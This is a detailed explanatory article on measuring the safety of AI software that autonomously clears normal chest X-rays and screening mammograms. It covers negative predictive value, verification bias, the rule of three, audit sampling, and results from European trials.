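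Vasilev and colleagues list the Danish tool as sorting 28% of films on its own. In the original paper, 28% is the share of normal films that the tool cleared (120 of 429). Those 120 films were 7.8% of all films, or 8.5% if the ten abnormal films it missed are included. This is the same mistake as with the Dutch study. A hospital that planned its staffing around such figures would greatly overestimate how much time its radiologists would have free.

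Physics World's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest X-rays* reports that the system in the London study identified normal films "with a 73% positive predictive value and a 99% negative predictive value". A "positive" here is a normal film, as in the Dutch study, so the 73% is the NPV of the cleared films and the 99% describes the films the AI did not clear. The study's counts match this: the AI cleared 545 films, and 147 of them, more than a quarter, were abnormal. A reader looking for the NPV of a normal-only boundary could easily take the 99% by mistake.

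### The pooled results

Vasilev and colleagues pool the eleven studies to estimate a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%, and they conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. The sensitivity is close to what most of the individual studies found. The specificity is much less believable. Its confidence interval runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, and it depends heavily on the Moscow and Indian counts, which both have a specificity of 100%. All but one of the other studies had a specificity below 80%, and the median in the review's table is about 71%.

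The review also gives a "weighted average" of 42.3% for the share of films cleared, but this is the plain average of the rows, so a set of 810 films counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting the rows by the number of films gives 77%. I would not rely on either figure, because the plain average includes the Danish and Dutch slips and the weighted one depends heavily on the Indian reconstruction.

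Vasilev and colleagues give their forecast of missed cases per 10,000 people tested, which makes it look milder than it is. Using the review's pooled figures, they expect 99 missed cases at a prevalence of 45% and 187 at 85%. Per 10,000 people cleared, those figures become 186 and 1,162, so at the higher prevalence more than one in nine clearances would be wrong.

The forecast's prevalences of 0.2%, 45% and 85% are odd too. They equal 100% minus the share of films cleared in the Indian study, the Moscow study and a British hospital study. The reviewers seem to have assumed that every film the AI refers is abnormal.

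### What to report beside NPV

A doctor can use NPV to judge how likely the report on a cleared film is to be wrong, which sensitivity alone can't show. In the Danish hospitals, one in thirteen cleared films was wrongly cleared, even though the tool missed under 1% of the abnormal films. A health authority needs to know how many of the sick the programme will fail to find, and for that it needs the share of all disease that the AI clears, or one minus sensitivity. A study has to report both figures to answer both questions.

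To calculate the share of disease that the AI clears, researchers need to know how many sick people there were in total, and a study with few sick people gives only a rough estimate. Even with 1,100 abnormal films, the Danish study's confidence interval for the share missed runs from 0.4% to 1.7%.

A hospital whose patients differ from those in the study can use the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se) / Sp, which is the chance that the AI clears a sick person divided by the chance that it clears a healthy one. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after the AI clears the case. For the tool with 96% sensitivity and 64% specificity, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.64, or 1/16. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds of disease start at 1 to 9 and fall to 1 to 144, which is equivalent to the 69 per 10,000 in the first table.

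Clearing everyone, or clearing people at random, gives a likelihood ratio of 1 however rare the disease is, so adding healthy people to the sample doesn't by itself improve the ratio. The Danish tool's ratio of 0.033 is better than the UAE software's 0.053, even though the UAE software had the higher NPV. If the two swapped places and kept their ratios, the Danish tool would miss about 5 cases per 10,000 cleared at the visa centres, and the UAE software would miss nearly 1,200 per 10,000 cleared in the Danish hospitals. But the ratio doesn't measure how much work the AI saves, and the Danish tool cleared only 28% of normal films, against 73% for the UAE software.

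Every reported NPV should come with the NPV of clearing everyone, which is one minus the prevalence. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* used NPV as its main measure in a sample where 458 of 522 films were normal, so a program that cleared every film would have had an NPV of 87.7%. In the UAE that baseline was 98.5%, and the software's NPV was 99.92%. The rate of disease was 150 per 10,000 among everyone tested and 8 per 10,000 among those the software cleared, a substantial reduction that the NPV alone does not show.

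Counts per 10,000 cleared are easier to compare than percentages that all begin with 99, but they can still hide an improvement. Bazhin and colleagues gave each of Moscow's 411 missed films to a second AI product. One product caught none of the 53 films it received and another caught 130 of 358, so the second check caught nearly a third of the missed cases overall. The team expects that using two products would also cut the share of films cleared, by up to 15% to 20%. If it did, the missed cases would fall from 13 per 10,000 cleared to about 11, and the NPV would rise from 99.87% to 99.89%. A hospital that saw only the NPV might well decide that the second product was not worth buying, so it would also need to see the number of missed people.

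NPV also gives every missed case the same weight, so a study should list what the AI missed. Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025) did this for Moscow in *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*. Of the 411 missed cases, 76 were healed fractures and 44 were calcifications. Another 188 were patches of infiltrated or consolidated lung, which can mean pneumonia or tuberculosis, and 78 were focal shadows, 12 of them more than 10 mm across. One of the 188 cases was a 28-year-old man who had gone to his doctor with a fever and a productive cough. The doctor heard crackles in his right lung, and the X-ray showed a shadow 103 mm across in the same place, but the AI classified the film as normal.

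## How can missed cases be counted when nobody reads the cleared ones?

To count missed cases, someone has to find out what conditions the patients with cleared films had. Before a hospital lets software act alone, it can compare the software's scores with radiologists' reports on the same films. Once the software goes live, radiologists stop reporting on the films it clears, so the hospital needs a different reference standard for them.

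### Five ways to check a cleared case

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the standard, but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as substitutes.

The original report is the easiest standard to use, since it already exists for old films. But using it means assuming that the radiologist was always right. A tumour that both the radiologist and the AI missed counts as a correct clearance, and one that only the AI flagged counts as a false alarm.

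A fresh panel of experts catches some of those errors, but only if the disease shows on the image. When radiologists reviewed the 46 interval cancers in the study by Moshina and colleagues, they judged that the screening readers had missed 8. Another 19 showed faint signs, and the other 19 showed nothing, so even a perfect panel would have called those last 19 mammograms normal. A panel can also overcount, because radiologists who know that a woman later developed cancer will probably look harder at her old mammogram. The Swedish study *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* warns that this could have inflated its count of missed cancers. A panel can reduce the problem by reading the old images mixed with healthy people's, without knowing which are which.

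A later scan can reveal disease that the first image did not show. For chest X-rays, a CT scan the next day would be ideal, but it costs money and exposes the patient to more radiation, so doctors order one only if they are worried. Screening programmes can wait for the next routine visit. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Norwegian researchers accepted certain mammograms as cancer-free only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. But after so long, a tumour on the new image may not have existed when the old one was taken. People who never come back also drop out of the count. In a British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers replaced women under 67 who had no follow-up with similar women who had some. That would bias the results if women who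 skip screening have more or less undetected cancer than others.

A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, comes closest to certainty. But the needle samples only one spot, and no doctor would take tissue from thousands of people whose images look normal. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, studied 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Doctors found cancer in 269 of the 414 women they biopsied and did not biopsy the other 55,167.

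A cancer registry collects diagnoses from a whole region or country, so a hospital can link it to a list of cleared patients to find those who were diagnosed elsewhere. The registry doesn't include undiagnosed cancers. It also doesn't cover pneumonia or collapsed lungs, so the hospital would have to search admissions and death records for those. The British researchers found that local data on interval cancers can be incomplete, so they added known cases until each screening service's rate matched its rate in the national system.

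A quick second reading and the hospital's own records are probably enough to count missed collapsed lungs. To count missed cancers, a hospital needs both a registry, to show that the patient had cancer, and a panel, to judge whether it was visible on the image.

### Testing only the suspicious cases

Partial verification means only some patients, usually those with a suspicious result, get the definitive test. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) use an invented screening programme of 500 people to show how much this matters.

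| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

A researcher who counts only people with a biopsy finds 55 with the disease, 50 of whom had an abnormal scan, for a sensitivity of 91%. But one in eight of the people who had a biopsy despite a normal scan was ill, and another 360 people had normal scans and no biopsy. If one in eight of them was ill too, the scan missed 50 people instead of 5. The same adjustment raises the number of ill people with abnormal scans from 50 to 67, so the true sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

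This correction assumes that the 40 people were typical of everyone with a normal scan. If doctors chose them because they had a lump, they were probably sicker than the rest, which would make 57% too low.

The bias can be severe under a normal-only boundary, because cleared patients have no routine reason to be tested again. Suppose an AI refers 400 patients who have a disease and clears 100 others who have it, and doctors later happen to diagnose 10 of those 100. From its records, the hospital would calculate a sensitivity of 98% (400 of 410), but the true sensitivity is 80% (400 of 500).

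Corrections also become unstable when few missed cases turn up, and a good screening test should miss few. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two ill people, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. A single missed case would have cut that figure to 70%.

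They also simulated a programme of 5,000 people in which a tenth got the definitive test. The true rate at which a sick person scored higher than a healthy one was 75%, where chance would give 50%. Five runs gave corrected estimates of that rate between 55% and 85%. Over many runs the estimates averaged close to the truth, but a single estimate was only about as precise as one from a study of 100 fully tested people.

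Researchers sometimes give patients with normal results a weaker check instead of none. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels). The researchers judged the other 74 to be free of clots because no sign of one appeared during follow-up. A small clot that dissolved unnoticed would presumably have counted as no clot, which would make the scan look more accurate than it was.

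### Why interval cancers take years to count

Breast screening programmes largely avoid this problem by counting interval cancers, which are found without anyone re-reading a mammogram. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss study, these cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, more often fatal and more likely to need invasive treatment.

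Counting the cancers diagnosed between screenings includes some tumours that AI did not miss, because they were invisible on the day of screening or did not exist yet. It also leaves out some that AI did miss. If AI clears a woman with a slow-growing tumour, radiologists may find it at her next screening, where it will count as a success for the programme.

Counting missed cases takes at least as long as the gap between screenings, which is three years in the UK. MASAI, a Swedish trial in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. The researchers planned to follow them for at least two years and then allow six months for all the reports to arrive, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results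 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined, and the supplier may well have replaced the software by then.

The trial also shows that such a count requires many people. Among nearly 106,000 women, there were only roughly 175 interval cancers, or 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With so few cancers, Gommers and colleagues could not rule out that AI raised the rate by 18% or lowered it by 35%.

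MASAI could compare the two rates because it put women into separate groups. In the Stockholm study, by contrast, two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram, and two radiologists discussed the case if any of the three readers flagged it. If the AI missed a cancer that a radiologist spotted, doctors treated the woman, so her cancer never became an interval cancer, and nobody can observe what would have happened if only the AI had read her mammogram. The interval cancers that did occur came mainly from women whom all three readers had cleared, so they count equally against every strategy.

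Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot compare interval cancer rates. They add that it cannot directly measure sensitivity or negative predictive value, because some women who had no biopsy may have had cancer. It can compare how many cancers each strategy found, and the team planned a 23-month follow-up to estimate the rest.

A Spanish trial that tested a normal-only boundary has the same limitation. Its AI cleared 19,917 mammograms, and radiologists who read them anyway found cancer in 11 of the women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. That rate of 5.5 per 10,000 cleared is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancer the radiologists also missed.

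### How many cleared cases are enough?

A hospital may check some cleared cases and find nothing wrong. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* uses a similar example, in which a hospital stops monitoring the hearts of patients it considers low-risk, and none of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but it may not be zero.

To find out how high it could be, suppose that a share p of cleared cases are missed cases. The chance that one cleared case is truly normal is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a run of n normal cases would have only a 5% chance of happening:

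(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations without complications. For the 100 heart patients, the upper limit is 3%.

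To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared cases are missed, a hospital would have to check 30,000 of them and find no misses. If it finds one, it needs a total of about 47,000 cases, and if it finds two, about 63,000. Even if the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, a sample of 30,000 will include at least one miss, and so fail the test, 78% of the time.

All 30,000 cases need a thorough check. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how long they followed the patients. If the radiologists who re-read the films catch only half of the misses, finding none in 30,000 shows that the rate is below 2 in 10,000 rather than below 1 in 10,000.

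*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule of three also applies to each subgroup of patients. If 10% of the 30,000 cleared patients are over 75, the hospital has checked only 3,000 people of that age, so their upper limit is 1 in 1,000. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the hospital would have to check 30,000 people over 75.

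Testing many subgroups requires even more cases, because each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the formula for other confidence levels. To be 95% confident about all twenty subgroups at once, a hospital would have to replace the 3 in the rule with a 6, and would then need 60,000 fully checked cases in each subgroup, or 1.2 million in all.

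When a disease is rare, an AI will miss few cases per 10,000 films it clears, even if it misses every patient who has the disease. A hospital therefore has to measure the share of diseased films that the AI clears. If one film in 5,000 shows the disease, 30,000 films will include only about six that do. Even if the AI referred all six, it could still be clearing up to 39% of diseased films overall. Showing that it clears fewer than 5% takes about 60 diseased films with no misses, which means searching 300,000 films or collecting cases from several hospitals.

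### Re-reading a random sample

The Royal College of Radiologists leaves the size of an audit to each department. It gives two example audits for software that detects collapsed lungs, but neither would work for cleared cases. The simple one checks only films that the AI flagged, so it cannot find a miss. The detailed one compares the AI's result with the radiologist's report, which a cleared film does not have. (This isn't yet a problem in the UK, where a person still signs every report.)

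Suppose a programme clears 20,000 cases and the miss rate is 5.5 per 10,000, as in the Spanish trial. Radiologists re-read a random 5% of the cleared cases and spot every miss among them. Those 1,000 cases will include 0.55 misses on average, and the chance that they include none is (1 − 0.00055)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 58%. If a fault then doubles the miss rate, the radiologists will still find no misses 33% of the time.

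| Cases re-read | Average misses found at 5.5 per 10,000 | Chance of finding none | Chance of finding none if the rate doubles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 (5%) | 0.55 | 58% | 33% |
| 2,000 (10%) | 1.1 | 33% | 11% |
| 5,000 (25%) | 2.75 | 6% | 0.4% |

Finding one miss in 1,000 cases doesn't help much either, because that happens about a third of the time whether or not the rate has doubled. The radiologists would have to re-read about 18,000 of the 20,000 cases, nearly all of them, to have an 84% chance of noticing a doubled rate and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. They would expect 10 misses at the old rate and 20 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 16.

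Eighteen programmes could reach the same total by each re-reading 1,000 cases and pooling their results, as long as they use the same software version and similar thresholds. The college already encourages hospitals to share audit findings. But pooling would be poor at revealing a fault in one hospital, such as a badly adjusted X-ray machine.

A small random audit is better at detecting a large rise in misses. If the rate rose to 50 per 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would include five misses on average, and the chance that the radiologists would find none would be less than 1%.

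Nash and colleagues suggest that trainee radiologists could report some of the films the AI clears, to learn what normal looks like. Their reports would also provide a cheap audit of the AI, though trainees would presumably miss more than consultants do.

### Choosing which cases to check

An audit can find more misses with the same effort if it concentrates on cases that scored just below the threshold. Of the 24 low-scoring cancers in the Norwegian review *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, 16 scored 5 to 7 and the other 8 scored 1 to 4, including three with the lowest possible score.

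Suppose the misses among the 20,000 cleared cases follow the same pattern, and each score from 1 to 7 has the same number of cases. If the radiologists take 800 of their 1,000 cases from scores 5 to 7, the chance of finding no misses falls from 58% to 47%. This gain is modest, and it complicates the arithmetic because the radiologists check a smaller share of the low-scoring cases. Each miss they find with a high score represents about 11 in the whole programme, and each miss with a low score represents about 57. If they skipped the low scores altogether, they would never find the AI's most confident mistakes, which a slightly lower threshold would not have prevented.

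Auditors can also select patients by risk. American laboratories must rescreen at least 10% of the cervical slides that their staff call negative, and the sample must include women with a higher than average chance of developing cancer. Staff should not know in advance which slides the laboratory will rescreen. One laboratory, in a list of rescreening studies compiled by the CDC, the US public health agency, found errors in 0.28% of 3,962 slides chosen partly at random and partly from high-risk patients. Other researchers rechecked the old negative slides of women later diagnosed with cancer or a serious precancerous change. They found errors in 7.5% to 70.7% of the slides, depending on the study and on what counted as an error. Working backwards from a diagnosis is therefore an efficient way to find mistakes and learn what they look like, but these percentages don't show what share of all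 negative slides are wrong.

A seeded test case is an image with a known disease that the hospital adds to the software's queue to see whether the AI refers it. People who read cervical smears already take a comparable test. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations*, their proficiency tests use sets of 10 and 20 slides, which may come from laboratories' archives. Seeding gives an answer within minutes and takes almost no radiologist time. It is also the most practical way to test for rare diseases, since a hospital can seed 60 examples instead of waiting for them to turn up among 300,000 patients.

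Seeded cases measure how the AI handles those images, not how many patients it misses. Old images may fail to reveal a new fault. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a clinic where a routine upgrade to the mammography system changed the images, and the AI began to flag nearly half of them, three times as many as before. Mammograms saved before the upgrade would have received the same scores as always. A hospital that relies on seeding therefore has to keep adding recent images.

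Seeding can test the auditors as well. At 5.5 misses per 10,000, a radiologist who re-reads cleared films will see about 1,800 normal ones for every miss, and may stop expecting to find anything. If the hospital mixes in 40 films with known disease and the radiologist spots 30, it can assume that the audit catches roughly three-quarters of the visible misses, and adjust its estimate.

Registry linkage covers all 20,000 cleared patients instead of 1,000, and it can find cancers that no radiologist would have seen on the image. But cancers take time to appear in the registry, so a fault could continue for years. A hospital can shorten the delay by matching its list of cleared patients against the registry every few months. The first matches will be people diagnosed soon after the AI cleared them, whose tumours are the most likely to have been visible at the time. Radiologists can then read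 those images blind, mixed with normal ones, provided the hospital has kept the image, the score and the software version for every case it let the AI close.

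## What have the chest X-ray studies found?

Studies from Finland, Denmark and the United Kingdom have tested clearing on the patients whom hospitals and family doctors X-ray every day. These patients are generally sicker than the visa applicants in the UAE or the people at a routine screening in Moscow. In every study, radiologists or other clinicians also reported the films, so no patient's care depended on the software. The researchers used those reports, or a new panel's reading, as the reference standard, and none followed the cleared patients to see who later fell ill.

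### Finland and Denmark, 2022 to 2024

Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran ChestLink on 9,579 films of adults from primary care in Oulu. They counted a film as normal if it showed nothing clinically significant. The software cleared 1,701 films (18%). Nine of those had a potentially significant finding: four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint lung shadows and one small pool of fluid beside the lung. The software's sensitivity was 99.8% and its specificity was 36.4%.

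The Finnish team concluded that there was "effectively no compromise on patient safety", because the software cleared no tumour, collapsed lung or large pneumonia. By the rule of three, finding no such misses in 1,701 films is still compatible with a rate of up to 18 per 10,000. An older British study by Dyer and colleagues, which the team cites, found four serious misses among only 584 cleared films: a nodule, two masses and a patch of consolidated lung.

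The study by Plesner and colleagues in the Danish hospitals also tested ChestLink, on patients with a median age of 69. Two chest radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, labelled every film without seeing the AI's result, and they called a film normal only if it had no abnormality at all. This strict definition explains why nine of the ten abnormal films that the software cleared had only trivial abnormalities. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) shows some of these, including an extra rib near the neck and slight wear in the spine.

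The tenth was the only one of 617 critical films that the software missed. The patient was a 44-year-old man with chest pain, breathlessness and a faint pneumonia. The hospital's radiologist had also called his X-ray normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed the pneumonia.

Plesner's group then examined how strict the threshold should be. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) covers 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals. Both Danish studies used films from January 2020, so they may share many patients. This time a film with only harmless findings counted as normal, and 730 films (37%) met that definition. The AI's maker combined 85 scores into one, and the researchers calculated how many normal films the AI would clear at three levels of sensitivity. The numbers of abnormal films below are calculated from those sensitivities.

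| Sensitivity | Normal films cleared | Abnormal films cleared | Share of all films cleared | Abnormal per 10,000 cleared |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9% | 56 |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 18% | 337 |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% | about 610 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more normal films and 11 more abnormal ones, or 15 normal films for each extra miss. Lowering it again to 98.0% clears only about three more normal films for each extra miss. Few hospitals would want that second reduction, but Plesner used the 98.0% figure when stating, in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), that AI could report more than half of all normal films alone.

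The researchers also chose these thresholds using the same films they tested them on. A hospital has to set its threshold in advance, so it might get a different sensitivity. The 99.9% setting is especially uncertain because it depends on a single missed film. That film showed a barely visible rib fracture, which the team graded as critical and the radiologist had also missed.

### How 4.3% disagreement became 0.15%

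Researchers in Birmingham compared ChestLink with 82,761 clinical reports on inpatients and outpatients, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, a preview of a conference talk in December 2024. Language software sorted the reports and counted 37,048 as normal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 films, about 12% of the total. In 426 cases, ChestLink called a film normal but the clinician had reported an abnormality, which is a disagreement rate of 4.3%. The team considered 15 of the 426 clinically significant, or 0.15%. (AuntMinnie's wording leaves open whether the 426 are among the 9,821 or additional to them, but the percentages barely change.)

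Both percentages have the same denominator, so the whole drop comes from excluding 411 disagreements that were judged insignificant. The safety result therefore depends on those judgements, and AuntMinnie does not report who made them or what counted as significant.

The Finnish paper describes the same step in detail. ChestLink cleared 202 films whose reports the language software had classified as abnormal. The software had misclassified 46 of those reports. Two radiologists, both co-authors, reviewed the other 156 films and agreed that nine showed abnormalities that mattered. Counting only those nine lowered the rate of missed cases from 9.2% of cleared films to 0.5%.

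Many of the 147 findings they set aside were things like healed rib fractures and small bands of collapsed lung, and few doctors would object to leaving those out. But they also set aside anything visible only on a side view of the chest, because the software could not yet analyse side views. Some patients have a little fluid at the back of the lung that shows up only from the side, and a hospital that takes side views would want to know about it.

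The re-reading was also one-sided. The two radiologists re-read films that the AI had cleared, which could only reduce its count of misses. Nobody re-read the 4,926 films with abnormal reports that the AI had referred, although many of them probably showed equally trivial findings. The study counts all of them as significant disease that the AI caught. If half were trivial, sensitivity would fall only from 99.8% to 99.6%, but specificity would fall from 36% to 24%. The team checked the reports on the 1,499 films that both the AI and the radiologist had called normal, but that would not reveal disease that both had missed. One author works for Oxipit.

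Studies can differ on which findings count as clinically significant. Four of the nine misses in the Finnish study were slightly enlarged hearts. The Moscow team classed an enlarged heart as clinically insignificant, so by that standard the Finnish study would have had five misses.

### The 2026 British trial

The most informative recent result comes from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a year-long silent trial of a product called Annalise CXR Enterprise at five NHS hospital sites. In a silent trial, software analyses current patients' X-rays but nobody acts on its output. The product analysed 63,083 X-rays of adults and classified 12,422 as normal.

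Its NPV was 94% when measured against the clinical reports, so about 750 of those 12,422 films had reports labelled abnormal. In 412 cases the label was wrong because language software had misread the report. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle abnormalities or ones that overlapped other structures.

Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all 63,083 films, but it is 0.25% of the films the AI called normal. They suggest that radiologists could leave these films until last, which is more cautious than not reading them at all.

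| Study | Films | Share normal | Share cleared | Disagreements | Judged serious | Serious per 10,000 cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finland, 2022 | 9,579 | 48% | 18% | 156 | 9 | 53 |
| Denmark, 2023 | 1,529 | 28% | 9% | 10 | 1 | 77 |
| Birmingham, 2024 | 82,761 | 45% | 12% | 426 | 15 | 15 |
| Five NHS sites, 2026 | 63,083 | about 53% | 20% | about 340 | 31 | 25 |

The last column is a poor basis for ranking the products. The Danish figure depends on a single case, one man's pneumonia, and the Finnish team counted milder findings than those the Danish team called "critical". The two large British studies are the most useful for planning. A hospital that cleared 30,000 films a year at their rates would miss 45 to 75 significant findings that its own staff would have reported.

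### Do radiologists miss more than the AI?

Supporters of autonomy often argue that software should be allowed to clear films because radiologists miss more than it does. The 2023 Danish study seems to support this. The radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for abnormal films, against the AI's 99.1%. Radiologists missed 39 of 597 critical films (6.5%) in their reports, while the AI missed one of 617. (The totals differ because the team left out reports it could not classify.) Plesner told RSNA that the tool had "a sensitivity overall better than the clinical board-certified radiologists".

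According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, 190 of the reports' 299 misses were unremarkable findings. Radiologists at these hospitals do not routinely mention such findings, so they may have seen many of them and left them out. The researchers acknowledge that they "probably underestimated" the radiologists' sensitivity.

Other evidence also suggests that counting every disagreement with AI as a human error overstates how often people err. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff and colleagues used AI to look for mistakes in the reports on 25,104 films. The AI and the report disagreed on 20% of films at one institution and 25% at the other, but clinically relevant misses were rare.

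The AI achieves its high sensitivity by referring most healthy people, whereas the radiologists in the 2023 study correctly called about 92% of normal films normal. The Danish researchers think that a radiologist could match the AI's sensitivity by being equally suspicious, but that this would have no practical use.

For a fairer comparison, the 2024 study set the AI to the same sensitivity as the reports, 87.2%, so each missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal films. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether the AI or the report had made it.

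| Grade | What the grading radiologist would do | Missed by AI | Missed by reports |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | Call the referring doctor, check whether the doctor already knows, or ask for follow-up imaging | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | Report it and expect the doctor to act | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | Report it and expect no action | 80 | 100 |

The AI and the humans had the same number of misses, but the AI's included nearly twice as many critical findings. Only this difference in critical misses was too large to easily attribute to chance. The grades reflect one radiologist's view of what should happen next, and the study did not check patient outcomes. Still, because the study was blinded, it is the best available evidence that human misses tend to be milder than the AI's.

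Plesner's explanation is that radiologists consider the patient's situation when they read a film and the AI does not. If the request mentions a fall and pain on the left side, a radiologist will look hard at the left ribs. A radiologist who has last year's film can also see that a small shadow is new, but ChestLink did not use earlier X-rays in the 2023 study, and neither did the software that Schalekamp and colleagues tested. Some of the gap could also arise because radiologists may deliberately leave minor findings out of their reports. Those omissions would count among their 158 misses and make the misses look less serious overall.

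No hospital would let an AI clear films at a sensitivity of 87.2%. At 95.4%, the AI and the reports each had 14 critical misses, but these made up a quarter of the AI's misses (about 57 abnormal films) and only one in eleven of the reports' misses. Plesner concludes that an AI has to be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the present standard of care. He wants a live trial before hospitals adopt such a threshold widely, and RSNA quotes him elsewhere as opposing AI that makes diagnoses on its own.

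A more basic problem with the argument is that a normal-only boundary does not prevent most human misses. In the 2023 study, radiologists missed 39 critical films. The AI would have cleared one of these, the film of the man with pneumonia, and sent the other 38 to radiologists, who had already overlooked them once. The hospital would have missed 39 critical films with or without the boundary. The AI's marks on the referred films might help radiologists find some of the 38, but a hospital can get that benefit from AI that clears no films.

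This result still supports the boundary, because a radiologist would have caught no critical findings on the films that the AI cleared. The 2024 study was less reassuring. The AI, set to a sensitivity of 98.0%, would have cleared the film of a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. A radiologist had recognised it as suspicious and sent her for a CT scan. She would have been an extra missed case, even though the AI had fewer critical misses than the reports at that setting. The serious misses in the Finnish and two British studies were also extra, since a person had already reported each one.

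### Why the software clears so few films

The work saved by letting the AI act alone on normal films depends on what share of films are normal and what share of those the AI recognises. Both shares were 28% in the 2023 Danish study, so the AI correctly cleared only about 8% of all films. The saving in reading time would be even smaller.

Even 8% overstates the saving for a whole hospital, because the Danish study left out X-rays taken in bed. According to Keski-Filppula and colleagues, ChestLink can write a normal report only for an adult who stands for the X-ray, with the beam passing from back to front. Hospitals often X-ray their sickest patients in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, and a radiologist has to read all of those films.

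The software is more useful where most people are well. It correctly cleared 11.6% of the films from outpatients in the 2023 study. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, where 88% of the films were normal, a different product classified two-thirds of all films as normal, including 2 of the 64 abnormal ones. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, a clinic in Kaunas that performs 110,000 chest examinations a year uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. Oxipit also advertises that its AI alone reports up to 80% of "routine, healthy" chest X-rays at a clinic. That is a seller's best case, but it is plausible for check-ups and would be very surprising on a hospital ward.

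Norway is now testing ChestLink in hospitals. Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at the Vestre Viken health trust in which the software drafts reports for X-rays it judges normal and radiologists check them. Line Tveiten, who leads the implementation, hopes to drop the check once the trust has documented that this is safe. Slides from Norway's directorate of health present the project as the first on a national AI platform for radiology, which all health regions have the option to use. No results seem to have appeared yet.

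Vestre Viken has used an AI tool to look for broken bones for five years. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow* found that the tool helped emergency patients go home or on to treatment sooner but saved radiologists no time. Staff did not trust the manufacturer's certificate and documents until they had tried the tool on their own images. The chest pilot is also unlikely to save much reading time while radiologists check every draft. But it will let the hospital trust count how often radiologists and the AI disagree about the trust's own patients before it decides whether to stop checking.

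## What have the breast screening trials found?

Researchers have gone further in breast screening than with chest X-rays by running a clinical trial of a normal-only boundary. Programmes' thresholds come largely from earlier simulations, in which an AI scores old mammograms. Researchers then count how many of the cancers that radiologists found would have been missed if nobody had read the mammograms with the lowest scores.

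In 2020, Dembrower's group in Stockholm tested this on mammograms from a set of women that included 547 with cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, leaving the lowest 60% of scores unread would have missed none of the cancers found at screening. Leaving the lowest 70% unread would have missed 0.3% of them, and leaving the lowest 80% unread would have missed 2.6%.

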